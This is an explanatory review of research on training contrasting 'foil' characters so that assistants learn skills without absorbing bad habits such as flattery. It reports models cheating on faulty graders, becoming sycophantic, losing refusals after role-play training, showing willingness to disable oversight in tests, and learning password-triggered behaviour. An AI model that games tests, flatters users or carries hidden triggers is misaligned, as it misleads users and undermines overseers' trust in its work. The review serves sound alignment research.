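| A chatbot's name in varied descriptions (Berglund and colleagues) | who has the trait | correct behaviour 17% of the time, against 2% |
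| Good and bad tokens (Korbak and colleagues) | which kind of text comes next | toxicity of 0.0011, against 0.0141 |
| An instruction to pretend, in conversations (Slocum and colleagues) | the false story and a role | the model does not absorb the story |

### A weak and a stronger label for Merrick

A weak label for the café example would be "Warning: this conversation contains flattery. The assistant should not respond like this." A reply calling the café brilliant then follows in the assistant's usual place. If every example in the dataset has the same warning and the same sort of reply, the model can learn to praise bad plans without using the warning. This is very close to the flagged conversations in Mayne's experiment. Calling the conversation fictional would probably not help much.

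A stronger label would be the system prompt "You are Merrick, a consultant who wants the client's fee and calls every plan excellent, however bad it is." This prompt attributes the behaviour to another character and makes the praise predictable before the reply begins. The developer would also include a frank reply to the same plan, introduced by a prompt that identifies the assistant. If half the replies are Merrick's, a model without labels has one bit of uncertainty about whether a reply will be praise or frank criticism, and the two labels remove it. Some of this advantage comes from the dataset rather than the wording, because even the weak warning would become informative if the dataset also contained frank replies without it.

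Before any of these conversations, the model could read many differently worded descriptions of both characters. The negative result about Brennan Holloway suggests it is slightly better for these descriptions to say what the assistant does than what it never does. "The assistant never flatters anyone" is probably safe, but it still mentions the assistant and flattery together. "The assistant told her the café would lose money" avoids this.

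The developer also has to decide how the model should behave when there is no label. Korbak's model always began with the good token, but people often use an assistant with no system prompt, or with one that a company has written for its own product. Some of the frank replies should therefore appear with no system prompt, and others with a wide range of ordinary ones. Otherwise the model may learn how Merrick and the labelled assistant behave, but not which of them to follow when there is no label.

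## Does behaviour trained under one character spread to others?

A model may learn that the flattery in its training data belongs to Merrick and still become more flattering as the assistant, because both characters use the same weights. The best-documented case of a habit spreading this way is a goblin-related habit in ChatGPT.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could choose. The system prompt for Nerdy described a playful, wise mentor, and during reinforcement learning a reward favoured answers that fitted that description. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward also unintentionally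 gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

The Nerdy character produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The habit therefore mostly stayed with the character that had learned it. But when OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training, they grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt.

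A behaviour can remain heavily concentrated in one character even as it grows proportionally in others. Suppose Nerdy mentions goblins 78 times in 1,000 responses and the ordinary assistant does so once. If both rates double, Nerdy still mentions goblins 78 times as often as the assistant, but the assistant now mentions them twice as often as before. One more goblin mention in 1,000 responses would be harmless, but one more act of sabotage would not.

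The mentions of goblins probably spread in two ways. One was that rewards given under the Nerdy prompt changed weights that the model also uses to answer without that prompt. The growth in mentions during training is evidence for this, although OpenAI describes no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. The other was through fine-tuning data, which includes answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, and that model's use of the words rose again even though it never launched with a Nerdy personality. OpenAI does not estimate how much each way contributed.

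Recycling is the easier one for a developer of foils to prevent. If one of Merrick's replies enters the next model's training data without his system prompt, it becomes an example of the assistant flattering someone, so the developer has to keep the system prompt attached or delete the reply. *Split Personality Training* includes a similar precaution within a single conversation, where the software removes the honest character's reviews from the history before the main model continues. Removing flattery from the data afterwards would be harder than removing goblins was, because OpenAI could filter for the names of creatures, but no list of words identifies undeserved praise.

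### Distance from the default character

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* offers a way to predict how far a habit will spread by direct transfer. It hypothesises that a default character influences what a model does under every system prompt, and that each prompt adds a local character on top. On this view, training under a prompt that brings out a character close to the assistant changes the default character, so the new habit appears under every prompt, whereas training under a prompt that brings out a very different character mainly changes the local one.

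The researchers first checked whether a model's default behaviour persists under other prompts. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to accept harmful requests when it had no system prompt. A prompt telling the trained model to refuse such requests reduced its acceptance rate from 100% to 26%, but the original model had accepted none.

They then defined a measure of how well a habit stays in place. For a model trained under prompt *s*, let B(*t*; *s*) be how often it shows the habit when tested under prompt *t*. The narrowness of the training is

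Δ(*s*) = B(*s*; *s*) − average of B(*t*; *s*) over the other prompts *t*

If a model flattered 90% of clients as Merrick and 15% of people on average under other prompts, its narrowness would be 75 percentage points. A high score doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is rare under other prompts. In the invented goblin example, doubling both rates would also double the narrowness.

To measure how far each prompt moves a model from its default character, the researchers gave the model 10,000 passages of web text after the prompt and averaged its internal activity at the ends of the passages. They then took the cosine distance between this average and the average with no system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a similar measure based on a single internal direction. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on each of four habits under each of 15 prompts, producing 120 trained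 models. The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users about maths, and cheating on programming tests. The prompts included a secretary, an amnesiac, the echo of an extinct society and a string of random characters.

The further a prompt was from the default before training, the less the habit trained under it spread to other prompts. The correlation averaged 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B, so distance accounted for roughly half of the variation in the first model and a third in the second. The researchers recommend using distance to rank prompts, not to forecast exactly how far a habit will spread.

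They also looked for where in the text each habit was stored, by replacing the trained model's internal activity with the original model's at one place at a time. Restoring the original activity at the system prompt removed more of a habit that had stayed narrow, while restoring it at the marker that opens the assistant's reply removed more of a habit that had spread widely. In its work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI had already found a feature of the helpful assistant that is most active at this marker.

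Unusual prompts might confine habits for some reason other than distance, so the researchers changed the distance deliberately. They trained the model to answer under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt just as it would with no prompt, which reduced the distance from 0.0221 to 0.0014. When they then taught the model to cheat under that prompt, the narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. Narrowness also fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for false agreement and from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Some of the drop for false agreement may have come from the extra training itself, because similar training on two unrelated characters hardly altered the distance but still reduced the narrowness to 16.9.

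A model's earlier training made an even larger difference. Models that had learned to mention goblins only under a particular character's prompt mentioned them 63.8% of the time under that prompt and 0.4% of the time under others. When the researchers repeated the experiment with models that had already learned the habit with no system prompt, training the character raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

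This complicates the use of foils, because developers are most likely to want one for a fault the assistant already has. If the assistant flatters people a little, training Merrick might strengthen that habit instead of creating a separate one.

### Flattery spreads easily

Flattery also seems harder to contain than most habits. In the same experiments, models with no earlier training in the habit agreed with wrong answers 67% of the time under the training prompt and 46% under other prompts. The figures for cheating were 78% and 27%. Some of the false agreement may predate this training, but the contrast with goblins is still large.

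Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, reached a similar conclusion about spread between *topics*. They trained five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give flattering or unsafe answers in one subject and tested them in others. The rates in the two subjects followed a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(*p*_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*_trained)

Here *p* is the share of answers that show the trait, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share to a position on the normal curve. The slope β measures how strongly changes in the trained subject carry over to the other subject. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.5 for β, a model that gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical share were 90%, the home repair share would be 36%.

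For each pair of subjects, roughly the same line fitted all five models, with some exceptions for unsafe advice. For flattery, the rates in the two subjects were nearly equal, so a model that flattered people in 80% of its answers about law would do so in about 80% of its answers about sport. Any flattery that leaks from Merrick to the assistant is therefore unlikely to stay within business plans.

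Gentler training would not solve this, because changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting reduced the spread mainly by reducing how much of the trait the model learned. Mukherjee and colleagues limited the spread of unsafe advice more successfully by training only the last three layers of a model. The slope between medicine and home repairs, for example, was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three layers. The choice of layers made almost no difference to the spread of flattery.

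### Holding the assistant in place

A more direct remedy is to penalise any change in the assistant while training the other character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* does this with a method its authors call persona-preserving regularisation. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from written examples, training minimises

L(*θ*) = L_task(*θ*) + E_*x* [ KL( *f*₀(· | default, *x*) ‖ *f*_*θ*(· | default, *x*) ) ]

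The first term trains the model to show the habit under the habit's own prompt. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) to measure how far apart the predictions of the original model, *f*₀, and the model in training, *f*_*θ*, are on a request *x* when there is no system prompt.

The researchers tested the method under difficult conditions by training models to mention goblins and to cheat under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", where learned habits normally spread widely. They also trained Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, under a prompt that cast it as a homunculus, an artificial being made by alchemy. They then measured misaligned answers to questions unrelated to finance.

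| Model and habit | Training prompt, without penalty | Training prompt, with penalty | Other prompts, without penalty | Other prompts, with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, goblins | 56% | 61% | 39% | 5% |
| Qwen, cheating | 69% | 74% | 70% | 11% |
| Llama, goblins | 60% | 64% | 51% | 6% |
| Llama, cheating | 88% | 87% | 87% | 25% |
| Llama, misaligned answers as a homunculus | 67% | 61% | 28% | 2% |

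The penalty applied only to answers given without a system prompt, but it also protected most of the other characters. Mixing in the original model's answers, written without a system prompt, worked about as well as the penalty.

The homunculus is the closest thing to a villain in these experiments. Without the penalty, 28% of answers under other prompts were misaligned when the behaviour was trained under the homunculus, compared with 49% when the researchers replaced the character with an arbitrary session number. A random code and a date in 2031 also contained the behaviour less well than the homunculus did. This modestly supports using characters rather than meaningless tags, although a rate of 28% would be unacceptable in a real assistant.

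The method keeps the assistant as it was, including any flattery it already had. A developer could use it to stop Merrick from making the assistant worse, but it would not fulfil the more ambitious hope for foils, because the assistant would learn nothing from him.

In a reinforcement learning experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader, which gave full marks to any program that defined its own test and passed it. They measured cheating and correct answers under four system prompts, one of which forbade cheating.

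| Training method | Cheating | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 37–43% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 43–45% |
| Inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 38–40% |
| Penalty for changes under the training prompt | 0% | 39–42% |
| Penalty for changes under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 43–45% |

Penalising changes to the default character almost eliminated cheating, even under the prompt used in training, and the model still improved at programming. The researchers suggest that this works because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, and a model whose default answers stay the same is less likely to try cheating. In supervised fine-tuning, the bad answers are already in the data, so the model learns them regardless.

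This comes close to Sam Marks's hope that skills will spread but bad habits will not. However, cheating never became a habit under any prompt, so there was none for a character to contain. If the result holds for larger models, developers might not need a foil for this kind of reward hacking. Inoculation prompting did much worse here than in the experiments described earlier, though its results varied widely between runs.

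All of these results come from models with four or eight billion parameters. One or two sentences in a system prompt described each character, and most of the habits were mild. Behaviour trained under a character who develops over a long conversation, or who deceives people deliberately, may be harder to keep from spreading to others.

### How different should Merrick be?

If behaviour spreads less between characters who differ more, a developer should make Merrick as unlike the assistant as possible. *Story Imprinting* gives some idea of which differences matter. It gave helpful characters one quirk and their rivals another. When the rivals were dismissive, the assistant showed the rivals' quirk in about 10% of conversations and the helpful characters' quirk in about 50%. When the rivals were polite people who asked for help instead of giving it, the assistant showed the rivals' quirk in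 about 20% and the helpful characters' in about 30%. A difference in manner seems to limit the spread more than a difference in conversational role does.

Making Merrick human might not help much. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs influenced the assistant no more than stories about people did. Incidental details can matter, though, so Merrick should perhaps not have a diploma from a prestigious university. Characters with a mug or diploma from a university such as Stanford or MIT passed on their quirk 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for characters from less prestigious universities. The stories were otherwise drawn from the same set.

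Making the foil very different from the assistant conflicts with the best argument for having one. Merrick was supposed to show where tact becomes flattery, and a grotesque villain cannot do that. But a developer could give Merrick a strange manner while keeping his advice plausible and only subtly bad, though nobody has tested this. In another of the story experiments, the contrasting character was sarcastic, wrote in lists and ended every reply in French. The model tended to show that character's quirk more often when the system prompt specified more of these features. Merrick's distinctive voice might spread to the assistant too, as the goblins did, but it would be easy to notice and could warn developers that he was affecting the assistant.

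Giving Merrick a rich inner life is riskier. The researchers wrote stories in which a character gives good advice about spreadsheets and never mentions a preference, but has posture and gestures that suggest dislike of the work. After training on these stories, the assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional one 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories. If Merrick wants the client's fee, the assistant might pick up that motive too.

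### The safety cost of learning a role

Training a model to play a character can make it less safe even when nobody intends the character to misbehave. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each on a different character from films, books or real life. The model refused 98.5% of a standard set of harmful requests before this training, and the copies refused 74.8% on average afterwards.

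How much safety the model lost depended heavily on the character. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the murderer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of the requests, and the one trained as Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, refused 44.7%. Even respectable characters reduced safety a little: the model trained as Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%, and the one trained as a dutiful Queen Catherine refused 94.0%.

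This is evidence against foils, but it is weaker than it first appears, because each copy of the model learned a single role and there was no separate assistant to which the role's habits could spread. A model playing Freddy Krueger may help with a crime simply because the character would. It is harder to explain in this way why models playing respectable characters also became less safe, though ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals.

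Zhao and colleagues recovered much of the loss by treating some of the training examples differently. For each answer *y* to a request *x*, they calculated how much more likely the answer became when the model was told to play the role, and how much more likely it became when the model was also told to ignore moral and legal limits:

*s*_role = log [ π_role(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ]

*s*_unsafe = log [ π_unsafe(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*) ]

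Here π_ref is the original model without either instruction. If *s*_unsafe was larger than *s*_role, they counted the example as harmful and penalised the model for moving away from its original predictions on that example. They selected about 40% of Freddy Krueger's examples and 20% of Hawking's. The average refusal rate over ten characters and three sets of harmful requests was 95% before training, 73% after ordinary role-play training and 87% with the new method. The models played their parts about as well with the new method as without it.

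A developer could use something similar to limit a foil to one fault. Merrick, for example, has to flatter his clients, but he doesn't need to help them commit burglary.

### Separate characters or one set of preferences?

The behaviour of these models suggests that their characters overlap, and researchers have also looked for this overlap inside the models. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare the features of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, when it answered as the assistant, answered in one of four assigned roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story about other characters. At the three depths they examined, the assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the roles, but only 1, 7 and 4 with the stories.

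This evidence suggests that a model playing a role is still partly the assistant. Strengthening certain features could even bring the assistant back after a character had begun to speak. Danilov and colleagues report that each role keeps a core of assistant features and gradually adds its own in later layers, which fits the idea of a shared default character with local characters added on top.

Stories about Merrick may still be unsafe despite the lack of a shared core, because the assistant in *Story Imprinting* absorbed traits from the same kind of character. The comparison also counted only features that passed a strict series of filters.

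In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly offered Gemma-3-27B a choice of two tasks and used its choices to score how much the assistant liked each task. They then found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted these scores, and tested whether it also predicted other characters' preferences.

The direction weakly predicted an evil character's preferences, with a correlation of +0.243 between its predictions and the character's own choices. If it simply recorded the assistant's tastes, it should have failed here, because the evil character's preferences had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. The two characters seem to partly share an internal signal for "this is a task I want", though they want different tasks. When Gilg and colleagues added the direction to one task and subtracted it from the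 other, they could raise the chance that a character would choose a given task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six characters. In open-ended conversation, adding the direction under the evil prompt appeared to make the model *more* evil.

Training a foil could therefore have two different effects. It might change what the shared signal responds to while Merrick is speaking, which would leave the assistant's preferences unchanged. Or it might change the signal itself, or how the model acts on it, which would affect every character. The experiment used prompts rather than training on a villain, so it doesn't show which effect to expect. The researchers found no clear sign of a single hidden agent with its own preferences behind all the characters. But each direction was somewhat biased towards the character it was trained on, so the preferences are not completely shared either.

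### Corrupted or miscast?

Bad training could make an assistant worse in two ways. It could affect the model's characters in general, so that the assistant, a tutor and a pirate all become a little crueller. Or it could lead the model to play a villain when it should play the assistant, while the tutor and the pirate stay as they were. A foil could plausibly remedy the second problem, because the villain's behaviour would be trained under a separate character, such as Merrick. It would do much less to stop cruelty from spreading across all the characters, since training on Merrick's lines could also change how the others behave.

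*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* provides evidence that behaviour trained under one character can corrupt others, though not simply by making them crueller. The researchers fine-tuned four large models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model then answered 30 moral questions ten times as each of 100 characters, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before the training, 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Characters such as a Himalayan tour guide lost much of their nuance, although the assistant was the only character in the training data.

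The characters also became less consistent. The stability of their answers to repeated questions fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself. But insecure code led to more extreme inconsistency. In GPT-4o, 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question received answers at least four points apart after training on insecure code, compared with two after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

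Miscasting alone does not explain these results well. The original models rated care and fairness low when told to play a toxic character, whereas the models trained on insecure code mostly rated both high when they answered as themselves. However, the average answers of different characters moved further apart after the bad training, which one would not expect if the characters were merging. The researchers attribute this to the more extreme answers.

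Their evidence from the models' internal representations is weaker. In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, the effective number of dimensions along which characters differed fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about seven percentage points more than after training on secure code. They trained only one model in each condition. In preliminary measurements on smaller open models, the number of dimensions instead rose after every kind of fine-tuning. Those measurements showed signs of both corruption and miscasting. Fine-tuning moved the representations of all the characters in broadly the same direction, and the assistant's moved furthest from the rest in the most misaligned models. But harmless training also caused a shared shift, so such a shift is not necessarily a sign of corruption.

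None of these models learned its bad behaviour from a labelled foil, and a label might prevent some of the damage. To find out, developers would have to test the assistant in other personas as well as its default one. Many businesses give an assistant its own name and manner, and one that stays frank with no system prompt could still flatter users when a bank asks it to be "Sunny, your cheerful savings guide".

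## What do contrasting good examples add?

In the calculations with invented numbers, only the assistant's frank replies made it less of a flatterer. Those replies may also be the best way to keep Merrick's flattery out of a persona like Sunny. Experiments can measure what good examples contribute by changing only those examples or the prompts that come before them.

### What one label leaves open

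Suppose the café set contained only Merrick's replies. In each one he correctly works out how many customers the café needs, then praises the plan anyway. The developer wants the assistant to learn the sums but not the praise. At least four rules would fit this data.

| Rule the model might learn | As Merrick | With no system prompt | With an order not to flatter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the sums and flatter everyone | sums, praise | sums, praise | sums, praise |
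| Do the sums always, flatter only as Merrick | sums, praise | sums, frank verdict | sums, frank verdict |
| Do the sums always, flatter if the prompt mentions flattery | sums, praise | sums, frank verdict | sums, praise |
| Do the sums and flatter only as Merrick | sums, praise | neither | neither |

All four rules predict Merrick's replies equally well, so by Bayes' rule no number of those replies can favour one rule over another. The assistant's behaviour then depends on the model's assumptions before training. A frank reply that includes the sums, given with no system prompt, is evidence against flattering everyone and against doing the sums only as Merrick. But it cannot show whether the word "flattery" in a prompt should trigger the praise. To show that, the training data must include a frank reply to a prompt that mentions flattery without asking for it.

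Researchers working with the Center on Long-Term Risk argue that ordinary inoculation prompting has the same gap, because every training example begins with the same request for the unwanted behaviour. They attribute two known faults of the method to this gap. The first is leakage, where the unwanted behaviour appears under prompts that don't ask for it, and the second is that the behaviour the developer wants can weaken once the request is gone.

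### Clean examples under many prompts

Their remedy, stratified inoculation prompting, splits the training data into "clean" answers, which show only the wanted trait, and "mixed" answers, which also show the unwanted one. The mixed answers keep the inoculation prompt, while the clean answers are paired with various prompts that do not request the unwanted trait.

In one setting, the model should learn to answer in French without learning to write in capitals. It trains on 5,000 examples, of which 3,750 are French answers in capitals under the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS". The other 1,250 are French answers in normal type, made by repeating 250 different answers about five times each. Clean answers make up a quarter of the training examples, but the developer needs only 250 different ones, equal to 5% of the total. The same approach would work for the café set.

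| In the French experiment | In the café set |
| --- | --- |
| Mixed answers under a request for capitals | Merrick does the sums and praises the plan, under his own system prompt |
| Clean answers under an ordinary prompt, such as "Please act as a supportive assistant" | The assistant does the sums and gives a frank verdict, under an ordinary prompt |
| Clean answers under an irrelevant statement about snow leopards | The same frank replies under an irrelevant statement |
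| Clean answers under an instruction to use only lower case | The same frank replies under an instruction to be candid |
| Clean answers under an order to reject the request for capitals | The same frank replies under an order not to act as Merrick |

The match is not exact, because the inoculation prompt tells the assistant itself to misbehave, whereas Merrick is someone else.

The full paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk covers six settings, up from five in the first write-up, and uses models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The unwanted traits were flattery, writing in capitals, a poetic style, and dangerous advice about extreme sports, money or medicine. Each came mixed with a harmless trait worth learning, such as using technical terms or giving historical background.

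The stratified version leaked less than ordinary inoculation on the same data in all six settings, even under kinds of prompt it was not trained on. It also preserved more of the wanted trait on average. Under a standard helpful-assistant prompt, it showed the unwanted trait about as rarely as a model trained on 5,000 different clean answers. But across all the prompts that did not ask for the unwanted trait, its average leakage was higher than that model's.

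So a developer with 5,000 frank replies has little reason to add Merrick's. If the developer has only 250, Merrick's replies are useful because they also contain the sums. Models trained on the 250 clean answers alone learned much less of the wanted trait, and in some settings, training them for longer made many of their answers unusable.

One result is more encouraging for foils. In the three settings with dangerous advice, the stratified method led to less emergent misalignment than ordinary inoculation. Its estimated rates were also slightly lower than after training on clean answers alone, which is consistent with the more ambitious hope that a model can behave better after seeing labelled bad advice than after seeing none. But training on clean answers alone leaves out the varied prompts as well as the bad advice, so the prompts may explain the difference.

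### How many prompts, and how many examples?

To isolate the effect of the prompts, the researchers kept the training answers the same, repeated none of them, and compared three ways of introducing the clean 5%. Using one ordinary helpful-assistant prompt instead of the inoculation prompt reduced average leakage and preserved more of the wanted trait. Using many different prompts reduced leakage further and made no clear difference to the wanted trait.

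This roughly fits the table of rules. A single ordinary prompt shows that the wanted trait belongs outside the inoculation prompt, but it gives only one example of where the unwanted trait should be absent. In the poetic-style setting, one ordinary prompt even led to more leakage than inoculating everything.

Repeating the clean answers also helped. Ordinary inoculation improved on both measures when the researchers gave it the same repeated answers, but the stratified method still did better. Repeating the 250 clean answers reduced leakage about as much as using 1,250 or 2,500 different ones without repetition. Even 50 clean answers became more effective when repeated, though increasing their share of the training further did not always help.

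Clean answers also have to demonstrate what the developer wants the assistant to learn. In the French setting, the researchers replaced the clean answers with ones that were neither French nor in capitals. The model still avoided capitals by default, but it learned hardly any French, even though three quarters of its training examples were in French. By analogy, curt refusals to praise the café might stop the assistant flattering people without teaching it to work out how many customers the café needs.

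### Mistakes in sorting

The researchers wrote the clean and mixed answers themselves, so they knew which was which. A developer with real data would have to sort it and would make mistakes. To see how much such mistakes matter, the researchers deliberately put some answers in the wrong group.

Mixed answers in the clean group raised leakage substantially, while clean answers in the inoculated group did little harm, even though the same error rate affected three times as many examples in that larger group. A developer who is unsure about a reply should therefore attribute it to Merrick. This would put some of the assistant's good work under Merrick's name, but that is much safer than attributing his flattery to the assistant.

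Real mistakes may do more damage than these random ones. A classifier that recognises gushing praise but misses polite flattery would let the subtle cases into the assistant's replies. *Inoculate Everything* suggests that prompts could describe any uncertainty about how the data was sorted, so the model can take it into account.

Some independent evidence supports treating good and bad examples differently. *Research note on selective inoculation* used broader traits, with the bad trait in only some of the examples, and reports that inoculating only those examples is effective. This fits the earlier result from Tan's team, in which calling the assistant malicious throughout a half-secure dataset gave little protection.

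### Weakening or locking the label

Stratified inoculation leaves the original request as a reliable way to bring out the unwanted behaviour. The researchers tested two ways to limit this.

The simpler one, dilution, puts some clean answers under the inoculation prompt too. As the researchers replaced more of the mixed answers under that prompt with clean ones, up to half, the unwanted trait under it fell roughly in proportion. Average leakage under other prompts hardly changed. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's first write-up, adding clean answers under reworded requests for the trait sharply reduced it under new requests, but not under the exact original wording.

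For the café set, dilution would mean having Merrick sometimes give a frank verdict. Anyone who prompted the model to play him would then get less effective flattery, but his name would also become a less reliable label for flattery.

The other method adds a password, "dziew", which is a rare fragment of text that each model processes as a single unit. Mixed answers come with the inoculation prompt plus the clause "only when dziew is present". Among the clean answers, 30% have the same inoculation prompt and the rest have the varied prompts. Three quarters of the clean answers also come with a wrong password, and the others have none.

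In all six settings, the correct password brought out much more of the unwanted trait than any of the 12 wrong or altered passwords. A company could therefore delete the password from users' messages before they reach the model. In some settings, though, the password brought out part of the trait even under an ordinary prompt, so it had partly become a trigger by itself.

All of this work used supervised fine-tuning with one wanted and one unwanted trait at a time. The researchers did not test whether the separation survives later reinforcement learning, and they did not run an automated search for prompts that would break it.

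### Older ways of learning from bad answers

Developers were training models on bad answers well before anyone proposed foils. In preference optimisation, the model sees two answers to the same request and learns to favour the better one. One widely used version, direct preference optimisation, dates from 2023 and minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(*y*_good | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_good | *x*) ) − log( π(*y*_bad | *x*) / π_ref(*y*_bad | *x*) ) ] )

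Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before this training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model should separate the two answers. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one.

In the café example, both answers would come from the assistant, with the frank verdict as the good answer and the glowing one as the bad answer. Training makes the assistant less likely to give the glowing verdict and doesn't assign it to another character. The model therefore never practises being a flatterer, which is a clear advantage over using foils.

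However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If the probability of a particular frank reply drops from 10% to 8% while that of the glowing one drops from 10% to 1%, the loss still falls, even though the good answer has become less likely. The method also needs a better answer to compare with each bad one, so a developer who has a thousand successful cheats and no honest solutions to the same tasks cannot use it. That developer could still attribute the cheats to a foil.

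Another approach keeps failed attempts in the training data and marks them as failures. For example, the training data for a flight-booking model might include attempts that ended with the wrong ticket, each preceded by a line that labels it unsuccessful. The model can still learn useful steps from these failures, such as how to search for flights. When the model is in use, it is prompted for a successful attempt. The labels are similar to Korbak's good and bad tokens because they describe the quality of the text.

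A failure label does not identify the speaker's motives, so it suits honest mistakes better than flattery. Merrick has not failed when he praises the café, because he wanted his client to leave happy. Naming him as the speaker can give the model an explanation for the praise that does not apply to an honest adviser.

### Teaching the assistant to recognise itself

Contrast examples can also teach a model to tell itself apart from other writers without showing it any bad behaviour. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained each model on 2,000 examples to pick its own summary of a news article over one written by an older version of Claude.

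They tested this on GPT-4.1 and two open models with 32 and 36 billion parameters, combining it with training that causes emergent misalignment. Their overall score, where lower is better, averages four tests covering false beliefs, answers to open questions, willingness to disable oversight and willingness to frame a colleague.

Self-recognition training was not an especially effective repair. Training on odd aesthetic tastes had raised GPT-4.1's score from 0.03 to 0.49. Self-recognition training then lowered it to between 0.05 and 0.08, as did training on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions. On the smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition was the weakest of these repairs.

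It worked better as prevention, when the models received it before the bad training. On GPT-4.1, it was the only one of the four that improved results on every test. It did not substantially increase misalignment in any combination tested, whereas on Qwen2.5-32B, correct financial or medical advice beforehand increased the misalignment that risky financial advice later caused. However, correct medical advice protected one model against risky financial advice better than it did.

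The contrast examples in the café set are very similar to correct advice, so their timing in training may matter. On this evidence, teaching the assistant to be frank first and introducing Merrick afterwards would be risky. Mixing the two kinds of reply, or finishing with the frank ones, is probably safer.

Some contrast examples might not need to be about business plans. Tagade and colleagues also mixed the original GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself into the training on odd tastes. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary instructions or using an inoculation prompt did. Combining the descriptions with the inoculation prompt reduced it further, and the model still picked up some of the odd tastes. However, the largest set of descriptions increased the training data by 50%, while an inoculation prompt requires no extra data.

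The researchers think that emergent misalignment comes from an unstable assistant character, not from the model adopting a coherent villain. After bad training, most of their models gave many different answers when asked 100 times who they were. Deliberately confusing the two open models about which summaries they had written also made the effects of bad training worse. If this view is right, giving Merrick his own name solves only part of the problem, and the assistant needs strengthening too. But the view doesn't cover GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which could still say who it was, and the interventions based on self-recognition and self-description worked less well there.

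Another of their results supports keeping bad examples away from the assistant's name. Qwen2.5-32B normally receives a system prompt that identifies it as Qwen, including during fine-tuning unless someone removes it. Removing this prompt from the bad examples reduced misalignment for all three datasets, and by more than half for risky financial advice. But if the tests still used the Qwen prompt, some of the improvement may have come from the mismatch between training and testing.

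### Training only the later layers

Contrast examples change the training data, but a developer can also choose which parts of the network to train. The slopes that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for unsafe advice favour training only the last three layers, but a line with a gentler slope can still start higher.

The researchers therefore compared pairs of models that gave unsafe advice about equally often in the trained subject. One model in each pair had learned through its first three layers and the other through its last three. Across 1,450 comparisons, using the later layers reduced unsafe advice in other subjects by a median of two percentage points. But many of these models had barely learned the behaviour. In the 376 comparisons where both models gave unsafe advice at least half the time in the trained subject, the median reduction was 28 points, and 94% of the comparisons showed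 a reduction.

This would be most useful for a foil whose behaviour the model learns thoroughly, provided that behaviour spreads between characters the way it spreads between subjects, which the experiment did not test. It helps little with Merrick, because flattery spread just as easily whichever layers the researchers trained.

Training only later layers might also prevent useful skills from spreading. When the researchers taught one model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages this way, its performance on those passages was less closely linked to its performance on other kinds of text and in other languages. In Sam Marks's version, the foil learns a skill for the assistant's benefit, so a developer who trained only later layers could lose some of that benefit along with the bad habits. The researchers don't yet know why the choice of layers matters.

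### Keeping a character in separate weights

*Split Personality Training* separates the characters more completely by giving the second one, an honest reviewer, its own weights in an adapter. The reviewer also learned from a contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote each task with two system prompts, one neutral and one that tempted the model to misbehave. For a task involving an essay, the tempting prompt might tell the model to avoid upsetting the essay's author. Claude then saw the answers to both prompts before writing the review that the adapter would learn to produce.

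The reviewer detected cheating with 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for an ordinary Llama model that read the same answers but hadn't written them. A reviewer whose training left out flattery and every topic related to cheating did just as well overall, so it seems to have learned to report misbehaviour in general.

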